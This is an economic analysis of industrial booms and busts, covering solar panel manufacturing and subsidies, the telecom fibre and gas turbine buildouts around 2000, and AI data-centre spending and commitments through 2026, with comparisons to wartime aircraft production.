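The world figures in this table are for finished panels and come from *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025*, a report by the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS, 2025). The Chinese figures to 2013 come from Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition* and are for cells, the parts of a panel that turn light into electricity. Those from 2022 are for panels. The Chinese figures for 2022 and 2023 are world output multiplied by the Chinese shares in *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2025). TaiyangNews' *China Solar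 PV News Snippets* gives the Chinese industry association's figures for 2025. A gigawatt (GW) of panels can deliver a million kilowatts in full sun.

| Year | World output (GW) | Annual multiplier | Chinese output (GW) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.2 | 1.74x | 0.04 | 3.1x |
| 2005 | 1.5 | 1.32x | 0.13 | 3.2x |
| 2006 | 2.1 | 1.35x | 0.34 | 2.7x |
| 2007 | 4.0 | 1.92x | 1.2 | 3.5x |
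| 2008 | 7.1 | 1.77x | 2.5 | 2.1x |
| 2009 | 11.3 | 1.60x | 5.2 | 2.0x |
| 2010 | 21.4 | 1.90x | 12.9 | 2.5x |
| 2011 | 36.6 | 1.71x | 24.3 | 1.9x |
| 2012 | 36.5 | 1.00x | 24.1 | 1.0x |
| 2013 | 39.9 | 1.09x | 26.9 | 1.1x |
| 2014 | 46.0 | 1.15x | – | – |
| 2015 | 62.7 | 1.36x | – | – |
| 2016 | 78.1 | 1.25x | – | – |
| 2017 | 105 | 1.35x | – | – |
| 2018 | 116 | 1.10x | – | – |
| 2019 | 140 | 1.21x | – | – |
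| 2020 | 179 | 1.28x | – | – |
| 2021 | 242 | 1.35x | – | – |
| 2022 | 379 | 1.56x | about 295 | – |
| 2023 | 612 | 1.62x | about 518 | 1.8x |
| 2024 | 726 | 1.19x | 627 | 1.2x |
| 2025 | 694 | 0.96x | 575 | 0.9x |

World solar panel output grew fastest in 2007 and 2010, nearly doubling in each of those years. From 2006 to 2011 it grew 1.78x a year, about as fast as Denain and Rivière's estimate for shells after 2022 and more slowly than any of their Second World War cases. Solar stands out for how long it kept growing. Over the twenty years to 2024, output growth averaged 1.38x a year, doubling output about every 26 months.

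Chinese solar cell output at least doubled every year from 2004 to 2010, growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year on average. That is close to the wartime growth rate of American fighter plane production, and it lasted seven years. But China started from only 13 megawatts in 2003, less than 2 per cent of world output, and part of its growth came from taking market share from producers elsewhere.

### The cuts in Spain, Italy and Germany

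Spain's tariff was so generous that the country installed almost half of the world's new solar capacity in 2008. IEA PVPS says the authorities then cut support because they feared the cost, and that several other European countries had the same boom and sudden halt. It also blames established utilities, which saw solar as a threat and pressed governments to slow it down.

| Country | Peak year | Installed in peak year (MW) | One year later | Two years later |
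|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2008 | 3,279 | 49 | 525 |
| Italy | 2011 | 9,539 | 3,655 | 1,402 |
| Germany | 2012 | 8,161 | 2,633 | 1,190 |

Panel makers got through the Spanish collapse because Germany, which also guaranteed prices, more than doubled its installations in 2009, and world installations still grew 1.2x. In 2012, no other market grew quickly enough to offset Europe's decline. The European market shrank from 22 GW in 2011 to 10.3 GW in 2013, according to IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV 1992-2013* (2020). Factories ordered during the boom were still opening, and by 2013 the industry could make 60 GW of panels a year but was making 40 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

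Suntech, by then one of the best-known companies in the industry, had received emergency loans of 200 million yuan ($31.8 million) from banks in its home city, Wuxi, according to Recharge. It defaulted on its bonds in March 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary went into insolvency. Another Chinese company, Shunfeng, bought the Wuxi factories and then obtained a credit line of 980 million yuan from the China Development Bank to build solar farms in Xinjiang. The farms would put Shunfeng's enlarged production capacity to use, according to pv magazine's *Shunfeng PV secures $162 million credit line*. Suntech's investors lost their money, but the factories stayed open and a state bank helped fund demand for their panels. The chairman of Wuxi's development company told Ball he had learned that government support must be "very business-driven and rational".

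Yingli made more panels than any other company in 2013 and later also defaulted. The city of Baoding helped it by reselling idle land rights at a closed plant, which could have raised about $100 million towards a $157 million debt, according to PV Tech's *Yingli Green in further loan negotiations with Chinese banks*. The Chinese government also tried to reduce the number of manufacturers by publishing a list of approved ones. The list left out nearly three quarters of more than 500 companies, which then risked losing cheap state-backed finance, according to Foley & Lardner's *Winning*.

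German manufacturers had less help, and their cell output halved between 2010 and 2013, while Chinese output barely fell. Rescues probably explain part of the difference, but Chinese plants were also newer and larger, and the production figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

Governments then revived demand. China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011, and its installations rose from 0.5 GW in 2010 to about 11 GW in 2013. Japan, which also had a new tariff, installed almost 7 GW that year. Because new guaranteed customers had replaced the old ones, the industry's recovery from the first bust is weak evidence of what private buyers would have done alone.

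### Subsidies, falling costs and private buyers

The German economy ministry (BMWK) credits the guaranteed rates with giving renewable power a foothold against coal and gas. Their effect on later growth is hard to separate from that of falling costs, because the rates paid for more production, more production made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels made the same rate more profitable.

The sudden cuts offer a partial test of whether falling costs alone could sustain demand. Panels were equally cheap in Spain and Germany in 2009, but installations collapsed in Spain, which had cut its support, and doubled in Germany, which had not. Falling costs were not enough at 2009 prices, but a decade later they largely were. Spain installed less than 600 MW in every year from 2009 to 2018, then 5,300 MW in 2019 and about 8,500 MW in 2022, far above its subsidized peak. It is now one of the two leading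 European markets for power purchase agreements, long private contracts in which a company or electricity retailer agrees to buy a solar plant's output. Some Spanish plants sell directly into the electricity market without a contract. High electricity prices in 2022 also helped, so cheap panels do not fully explain Spain's recovery.

China's government cut support for solar in 2018, and the country's 2017 record of 53 GW of annual installations stood until 2021, according to Bernreuter Research's *China’s solar market is more dynamic than doomsayers predict*. World panel output kept growing through the downturn, by 10% in 2018 and 21% in 2019, because other countries bought more.

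But these buyers often had guarantees of their own. From the 2010s many governments replaced feed-in tariffs with tenders, in which developers compete to offer the lowest price and the winner gets a long contract. The winning price may be so low that it contains no subsidy. In 2024 the lowest bids were $13 per megawatt-hour in Saudi Arabia and $39 in Germany. Even without a subsidy, the contract fixes the developer's income, and IEA PVPS reports that lenders and shareholders like state backing even where market prices are higher. In China, which installed 59 per cent of the world's new solar capacity in 2024, nearly every project above 50 MW had a long contract from a state-run tender.

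Private contracts are much smaller in total. In 2024, buyers signed power purchase agreements for at least 19 GW of renewables in Europe, between 15 and 25 GW in the United States, and over 27 GW in the Asia-Pacific region. Data centres accounted for almost 60 per cent of the US total. Together, these agreements equal roughly a tenth of the 602 GW of solar capacity installed that year, and some of them were for wind power. Households and businesses that install panels to cut their own bills are a larger source of private demand. Distributed installations, mostly on roofs, came to 233 GW in 2024. In many places they no longer need incentives, though it is unclear how many would have gone ahead without any.

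Solar kept growing even as subsidies per unit of electricity fell substantially, and governments still guaranteed prices for much of the market.

### Overcapacity since 2023

World solar installations grew by 93 per cent in 2023, 28 per cent in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). Manufacturers had built for faster growth. Their capacity rose from 483 GW a year in 2021 to 1,405 GW in 2024, and only about half of it was in use.

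Idle capacity is common in this industry. Utilization has not exceeded 74 per cent in any year since 2004. It was also 52 per cent in 2007, in the middle of a boom, partly because a factory that opens in December counts as a full year's capacity. Prices are a clearer sign of trouble. In December 2024 panels sold for 7.8 US cents per watt, while the Chinese industry association put the cost of making a common type at about 9.5 cents. IEA PVPS puts manufacturers' cumulative losses since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion. Buyers benefited from those losses through low prices, which kept installations growing.

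IEA PVPS estimates that annual installations would have to reach about 1,000 GW to make use of the existing factories. Replacing old panels will not supply the missing demand soon, because most panels in use are only a few years old. *Beyond 2050* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) models how production overshoots if the world installs more than about 70 per cent of the panels it will eventually need within one average panel lifetime. Production then drops when the stock is complete, and rises and falls with each round of replacement. In current solar scenarios, the swings range from 15 to 60 per cent of world production. The model leaves out prices and assumes that the total stock of panels eventually stops growing, so it describes a risk for the middle of the century and does not explain the present glut.

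Chinese officials call the price war "involution", meaning competition that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. Wang Bohua, the industry association's honorary chairman, said that government measures in 2025 helped steady prices and narrow losses, according to TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025*. Chinese panel capacity shrank by 5.8 per cent that year, but world capacity rose by 3 per cent because capacity outside China grew by nearly half, helped in part by trade barriers and production incentives in the United States and India.

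The improvement in prices did not last. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make most panels, fell by more than 40 per cent between the start of 2026 and late July, to 30–32 yuan a kilogram, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). That was below the average cost of production. Regulators responded with tighter limits on energy use, which take effect in January 2027 and should push out the least efficient plants. They also backed a common method of calculating costs, so they can tell when a company is selling at a loss.

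In August eight large polysilicon producers pledged not to sell below the cost benchmark (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). In October eight producers met behind closed doors in Hangzhou to discuss below-cost sales again, along with output cuts (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*, 2026), which suggests that the pledge had not been enough. Liu Hanyuan, chairman of Tongwei, one of the largest producers, said in November that the campaign had achieved little so far (李, *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件“反内卷”成功*, 2026). He thinks it has a better chance of succeeding in polysilicon than in any other part of the industry, since fewer than 20 companies make polysilicon and five or six of them own more than 80 per cent of Chinese capacity. Tongwei would gain from higher prices, so his optimism deserves some caution,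 but he had no obvious reason to understate what the campaign had achieved.

China reduced excess capacity in coal and steel from around 2015, according to pv magazine's *Why China is struggling to consolidate its PV industry* (2026). Its campaign to cut excess solar capacity has also had to contend with shrinking demand. In June 2025 China replaced its feed-in tariff for new projects with more market-based prices. Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline and installed a record 93 GW in May, but only 12.6 GW in October, according to TaiyangNews' *China Installed Over 315 GW AC New Solar PV Capacity In 2025* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they installed 110 GW, 54 per cent less than a year earlier.

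The rush in 2025 exaggerates that fall because it brought projects forward. If the last quarter of 2026 matches that of 2025, China will install about 185 GW over the year, a third less than in 2024. That would be near the bottom of the industry association's forecast of 180 to 240 GW, reported in OPIS's *China's Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand* (2026). SolarPower Europe, a trade group, expects world installations to fall by 8 per cent in 2026, the first decline in more than two decades, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. Its forecast assumes a drop of only 24 per cent in China. The loss of the fixed price is not the only cause, since crowded grids are also holding back new projects. But even panels sold for less than they cost to make have not kept the world's largest market growing without that price.

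## Optical fibre and gas turbines around 2000, built on private forecasts

American telephone and internet companies more than doubled their annual investment between 1996 and 2000. From 2000 to 2003, power companies expanded the country's oil- and gas-fired capacity almost nine times as fast as in the 1990s. No government had promised to buy the output. The companies and their investors relied on forecasts of internet traffic and electricity demand, and when the forecasts proved wrong, they and their suppliers took the losses.

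### Investment and fibre from 1996 to 2003

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the telecoms boom that began in 1997 to new technology and new regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to increase competition, and new carriers raised money to build networks alongside those of the established telephone companies. The investment figures below come from USTelecom (2019), a trade association, and cover American broadband providers.

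| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | – |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 1.18x |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 1.10x |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 1.28x |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 1.29x |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 0.94x |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 0.65x |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 0.79x |

Investment grew 1.21x a year on average up to 2000, then fell by more than half in three years.

The amount of fibre grew faster than spending. According to the federal telecoms regulator (FCC, 1996), long-distance carriers added only about 8 per cent to their fibre in 1995. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, they increased it about fivefold. In *What caused the telecom crash*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko compares that growth with advances in transmission equipment and actual demand. The annual multipliers below are calculated from his four-year totals.

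| Long-distance networks, end of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth over four years | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of fibre | about 5x | 1.5x |
| Data each fibre could carry | about 100x | 3.2x |
| Total potential capacity | about 500x | 4.7x |
| Demand | about 4x | 1.4x |

The total length of fibre grew only slightly faster than demand. Most of the surplus capacity came from equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre at once, which multiplied how much both old and new cables could carry. So even a carrier that had forecast its traffic correctly could end up with far more cable than it needed.

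### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

Most carriers' forecasts were wrong. Carriers widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about 12.5x a year. It had grown almost that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing made the internet a mass-market service, but after that it roughly doubled each year.

The growth claim first appeared formally in 1997, when it was already out of date. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traces it to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted the chief scientist of UUNet, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in April 1998. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department's version and the FCC's. In late 2000, the head of Level 3, another carrier, was still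 telling financial analysts that such growth proved fibre supply could not keep up.

UUNet's growth figures seem to have measured the capacity it was building rather than traffic. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, recounts that UUNet's chief scientist told a conference in May 2000 that the network's capacity doubled every four months, then wrote at the end of that year that traffic was only doubling annually. WorldCom later conceded to Dreazen that the hundred-day doubling figure described capacity, but denied misleading anyone on purpose. Other carriers had therefore taken UUNet's building programme as evidence of public demand.

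Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month, according to official records. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months through the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. To produce that much traffic, each of 500 million users would have had to transfer about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

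Odlyzko tested whether traffic was growing slowly only because links were full, using records from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, whose link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity that December, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth. Over nearly five years, traffic grew by 88 per cent a year and capacity by 165 per cent. SWITCH is only one academic network, but Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found similar growth elsewhere. They estimated that traffic on the American backbone was doubling each year. This estimate is loose, since most carriers kept their traffic figures private and they count anything from 70 to 150 per cent a year as doubling.

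Carriers also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to their entire networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10 per cent of long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls and private data lines each used 45 per cent, with voice growing by 10 per cent a year and private lines by 40 per cent. At those rates, and with internet traffic doubling each year, total demand would grow almost exactly fourfold in four years, as it did.

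A company with a realistic demand forecast could still fail because its competitors were too optimistic. Odlyzko wrote to the NANOG mailing list in 2023 that Global Crossing, which built a transatlantic cable, had assumed that demand would double each year and that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But rivals did obtain them, many drawn in by the exaggerated growth figures, and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

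### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Many of the new carriers could not pay for their equipment, so the manufacturers lent them the money. This is vendor financing. Suppose a carrier wants equipment priced at $100 million, which costs $60 million to make:

1. The manufacturer lends the carrier $100 million, and the carrier uses the loan to buy the equipment.
2. The manufacturer records $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit. It has spent $60 million and so far received only a promise of repayment.
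3. The carrier pays interest for as long as investors keep giving it money or its own customers pay enough.
4. If both sources fail, the carrier defaults. The manufacturer writes off the $100 million, which wipes out the profit and leaves it $60 million worse off, apart from whatever it recovers.

When a carrier defaults on a loan from its equipment manufacturer, the manufacturer also loses the carrier's next order, at a time when other borrowers are likely to be failing too. A demand guarantee moves the risk of an empty factory away from the producer, whereas vendor financing leaves that risk with the producer and adds the customer's credit risk.

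Lucent, the largest North American maker of telecoms equipment, was the most aggressive lender to start-up carriers, according to Tech Monitor. It lent to secure orders, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that its agreement with Winstar, a radio broadband provider, was worth $2 billion. In such deals, the carrier usually had to meet agreed milestones to keep receiving loans, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether it had.

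In April 2001 Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, although Lucent had given it several extensions. It filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that Lucent had broken a five-year supply agreement (Gregson, 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). A judge later awarded Winstar $244 million, CFO reports, and Lucent planned a $300 million charge to cover the judgment, interest and other costs.

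Taking equipment back from failed carriers helped only a little. Lucent's policy was to refurbish and resell it. An analyst quoted in eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* warned that this used equipment would push down the price of new equipment.

Tunguz, an investor who has compared this lending with Nvidia's support for its AI customers, puts Lucent's commitments at $8.1 billion, loans by its Canadian rival Nortel at $3.1 billion and Cisco's promised financing at $2.4 billion. The total of nearly $14 billion is small next to the $118 billion that American carriers invested in 2000 alone, so vendor financing cannot have paid for most of the boom. It mattered more to the newest and weakest carriers, and it concentrated their losses in a few manufacturers. Lucent and Nortel cut back such lending after the crash, according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of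 vendor financing model*.

### Unused fibre and falling prices

By 2002, carriers were using only 2 to 5 per cent of the fibre in the United States, according to Gabriel (2002), *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*, an analysis for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. This figure exaggerates the waste because, as Gabriel notes, laying the cable makes up only about 5 per cent of the cost of a working line. Most of the rest goes on the equipment attached to it. A carrier that was already digging a trench therefore had good reason to bury extra cable.

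Some observers denied that there was a glut. Data from the consultancy TeleChoice, reported in *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001), showed that more than 63 per cent of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity, counting only fibre with equipment installed. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that carriers often swapped or leased space on each other's routes, and concludes that these deals were excessive but the physical construction was not.

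Prices are stronger evidence of a glut. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 per cent a year for two years. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its price fell that much would have earned 30 per cent less, and many carriers had borrowed heavily, expecting to earn far more. Most long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States. That is about a third of what American broadband providers invested from 1997 to 2001.

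Odlyzko observes that total revenue from telecoms services kept rising, so the crash was worst for the equipment makers. New orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001. The manufacturers cut a fifth of their jobs in 2001, and by 2002 they were using 55 per cent of their capacity, down from 87 per cent in May 2000.

Later users got cheap bandwidth because carriers that shed their debts in bankruptcy could charge less. Those users benefited less from the fibre itself. In 2023 Odlyzko had the impression that much of it was never used, since better fibre soon came on the market. But carriers had commonly buried four conduits and filled only one, and some later pulled the better fibre through the empty ones. He presented this as hearsay and asked network engineers for real data.

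### The gas plant boom

Independent power producers led the rush to build gas plants after deregulation opened electricity markets to them. An independent producer without a long contract depends on the market price, whereas a regulated utility can usually recover the cost of an approved plant through its customers' bills. Gas plants were fairly cheap and quick to build, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011), and most of the new capacity was combined-cycle, in which a gas turbine's exhaust heat makes steam for a second turbine.

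The table uses figures from *Electricity-Only Plant Net Summer Capability*, which counts oil and gas plants together. The increases are net of closures.

| Year | Oil and gas capacity (GW) | Net increase (GW) | Annual multiplier of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 243.9 | – | – |
| 2001 | 279.4 | 35.5 | – |
| 2002 | 325.1 | 45.7 | 1.29x |
| 2003 | 362.9 | 37.8 | 0.83x |
| 2004 | 378.9 | 16.0 | 0.42x |

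The net increase averaged about 4.5 GW a year during the 1990s, though it may have accelerated late in the decade. The peak was ten times that average.

Manufacturers enlarged their factories to keep up. In the four years to mid-2002, General Electric (GE), the world's largest maker of power plant turbines, nearly doubled the number of its heavy-duty gas turbines in service. Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001) reported that in December 2001 GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, expected orders to fall only "a little" in 2002 and again in 2003. But customers accounting for 70 per cent of demand had already asked to reschedule deliveries. Electricity prices were weak, and some producers were struggling to raise money.

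Seven months later, GE (2002) forecast that its American gas turbine orders and shipments would drop by at least 80 per cent over two years, and announced 2,500 job cuts. The company said it had always expected orders to return to normal. If so, it had still misjudged how steeply they would fall.

Plants already under construction kept opening after orders collapsed. In 2003 American power companies added 48.8 GW of capacity of all kinds, a total they did not match in any year up to 2018, according to COMPRESSORtech2's *Gas-Fired Power Generation Increased In ‘18* (2019). Combined-cycle plants ran only about 34 per cent of the time that year, though their owners had planned on 50 to 70 per cent. Electricity demand was growing modestly, coal and nuclear plants were producing more, and gas prices rose sharply from 2003 to 2008.

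The plants were still usable when shale drilling later made gas cheap and gas plants began to take business from coal. The EIA reports that about half of the combined-cycle capacity operating in 2022 dated from 2000 to 2006. So electricity users gained more from the surplus plants than internet users did from the unused fibre, though the original investors had to sell or wait years for better conditions.

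### Growth without a guarantee

Privately funded fibre networks grew about as fast as some of the slower state-backed expansions. Fibre mileage grew 1.5x a year, compared with Denain and Rivière's estimates of 1.7x for artillery shells after 2022 and 1.78x for solar panels from 2006 to 2011. The fibre rate was about 1.4 times the 1.08x growth of 1995, a ratio at the bottom of their range for demand shocks. The American wartime programmes grew much faster. Potential fibre capacity grew at a similar rate to those programmes, 4.7x a year, but mostly because equipment improved, and carriers would have had to buy that equipment to use the capacity. The private booms were impressive mainly for their scale, since the telecoms industry was already investing $55 billion a year when its boom began.

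Whether the fibre and gas turbine booms ended sooner than expansions with guaranteed demand depends on the comparison. Telecoms investment rose for four years, and gas plant additions peaked within three years of the start of the boom. Aircraft output had grown for only five years when the Second World War ended. Solar output grew for most of two decades, but governments kept renewing their support, and growth stalled in 2012 when European countries cut theirs. A guarantee does not prevent a collapse if the guarantor stops buying, but it did mean that the American government, rather than the aircraft makers, owned most of the empty factories in 1945.

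American telecoms investment never regained its 2000 peak, even before adjusting for inflation. It was $102.4 billion in 2022, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), and $89.6 billion in 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Broadband Providers Invested $89.6B Last Year*. Caution after the crash may be one reason, but carriers also had spare fibre and conduits already, and better equipment let them carry more traffic over each line.

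### Turbine makers since 2024

Demand from data centres has given the turbine makers another chance to expand. In April 2025, GE Vernova, the energy company GE spun off in 2024, said that turbines ordered then would arrive in 2028 (Energy Connects, *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*, 2025). Its orders and reservations have since reached 100 GW (Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*). By July 2026 it was discussing deliveries in 2032 and beyond (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026).

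GE Vernova is expanding, but not on the scale of those orders. It plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Even at that rate, 100 GW would take more than four years. The company is spending $160 million on its main turbine plant in Greenville, South Carolina. E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand* reports that executives have emphasized getting more out of existing factories by automating them.

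Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* attributes the gas turbine industry's caution to the early 2000s, when excess capacity "almost" bankrupted the turbine makers. This overstates the danger to GE, which had $30 billion of service contracts and still forecast higher earnings per share for 2003. The link to today's caution is also an outsider's explanation. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in 2025 that the market needs "more gas for longer", and another executive said in Axios's *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025) that AI was not the only source of orders. Neither executive blamed the old bust for the pace of expansion in those remarks. The company's behaviour is consistent with a fear of overbuilding, but also with a manufacturer being able to charge more while turbines are scarce.

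A turbine factory takes a long time to earn back its cost. The podcast's article estimates that, at normal margins, such factories are worth building only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years, and suggests that data-centre companies could solve the problem by paying more. The three largest makers expect to sell roughly 100 GW of gas turbines over five years for about $100 billion, and together they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. Doubling the price would give them an extra $100 billion, equal to twenty years of investment at that rate. It would also raise power generation from about 7 to 14 per cent of the cost of a data centre, which a buyer might accept to avoid leaving expensive chips idle. But if buyers paid only on delivery, the manufacturer would still bear the risk while it built the factory. To remove that risk, buyers would have to pay in advance or sign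 orders they could not cancel.

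## AI data-centre spending since 2023 and the revenue behind it

The turbine makers' new customers have expanded less cautiously than the turbine makers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers (giant cloud and internet companies), expect their combined capital expenditure to reach $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them. Profits from search, advertising, software and shopping have paid for much of the expansion. To earn the money back, the companies need more AI revenue than they have so far.

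### Spending from 2023 to 2026

The four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $425 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure is derived from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The 2023 and 2025 figures assume growth of about 70 per cent a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The companies' guidance for 2026 implies growth at about the same rate. The table uses Fitzgerald's figures, except for Microsoft's third-quarter spending, which comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

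| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Third-quarter spending was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 1.4 times the 2026 total. That would be slower growth than in any year since 2023.

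The companies' combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell 70 per cent to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow, though a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after it reported those results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. As Chittum explains, investors were worried about Google Search, whose growth had slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third. If AI answers are taking customers from search, AI is weakening a business that helps fund it.

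### Commitments above $3 trillion

Companies also sign contracts for equipment, electricity and buildings years before they pay for them. Most of these commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers or the lease begins. According to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at the four hyperscalers and the software and cloud company Oracle at the end of October 2026. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same count, reports that about $1.3 trillion was for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases.

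The table gives the figures in company filings. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon as of 30 September 2026. The older figures for Microsoft and Oracle come from *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial report published in August.

| Company | Purchase commitments ($ billion) | Leases not yet begun ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
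| Alphabet | 924 | 131 |
| Meta | 455 | 356 |
| Amazon | 254 | 165 |
| Microsoft | – | 329 |
| Oracle | – | 260 |

The companies count their purchases differently. Where price or volume can vary, Alphabet reports the maximum it might have to pay, while Amazon and Meta report the minimum. Alphabet also includes about $122 billion, mainly in open purchase orders, whereas Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can cancel. Some of the reported purchases are unrelated to data centres, including content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and headsets and other consumer hardware at Meta.

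Even so, the growth is too large to come from accounting choices alone. Alphabet's total was nearly eight times that of a year earlier. It rose from $902 billion in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, to more than $1 trillion in October, while Meta's rose from nearly $700 billion to more than $800 billion. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that an earlier count by the newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of such liabilities at five companies, more than their $1.35 trillion of reported debt.

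These contracts give suppliers something close to guaranteed demand. Many of Alphabet's energy agreements, some of which run until 2054, are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige it to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it. As long as Alphabet is solvent, the power company loses little if AI customers fail to appear. Alphabet bears that loss instead, much as the American government did when it owned the wartime aircraft plants, although the government, unlike Alphabet, did not need its plants to make a profit.

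Oracle's position is riskier because it has less income from other businesses. Its future leases run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that their terms may not match its contracts with customers. If a customer leaves after five years, Oracle could still owe rent for another decade or more. Other tenants have kept more freedom to leave. Meta initially agreed to rent its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for only four years, though it promised to cover some of the bondholders' losses if it leaves early, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

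### Compute and aircraft

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. That is slightly faster than the growth in American aircraft output, which roughly tripled in both 1940 and 1941, though the aircraft figure is for yearly production rather than the total stock.

The compute figure covers all the chips in existence, while the aircraft multipliers measure yearly production. A factory that makes one machine in its first year and two in its second has doubled its output but tripled the number of machines in existence. The fairer comparison with aircraft is the compute added each year, which was 2.7x as much in 2025 as in 2024.

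The other difference is that compute rises as chips improve, while an aircraft count treats every plane alike. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that single-chip performance has improved by about 1.6x a year since 2015. If the chips sold in 2025 improved at that average rate, the number sold grew by only about 1.7x. Total airframe weight is therefore a closer equivalent to compute.

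| | Growth in number | Growth in weight or compute |
|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft, yearly average 1940–44 | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| AI chips, 2025 | about 1.7x | 2.7x |

By this comparison, compute is growing about as fast as wartime aircraft production did by weight, but the number of chips made is growing more slowly than the number of planes did. A heavier bomber needed more aluminium and hours of work, whereas much of the gain from a better chip comes from its design.

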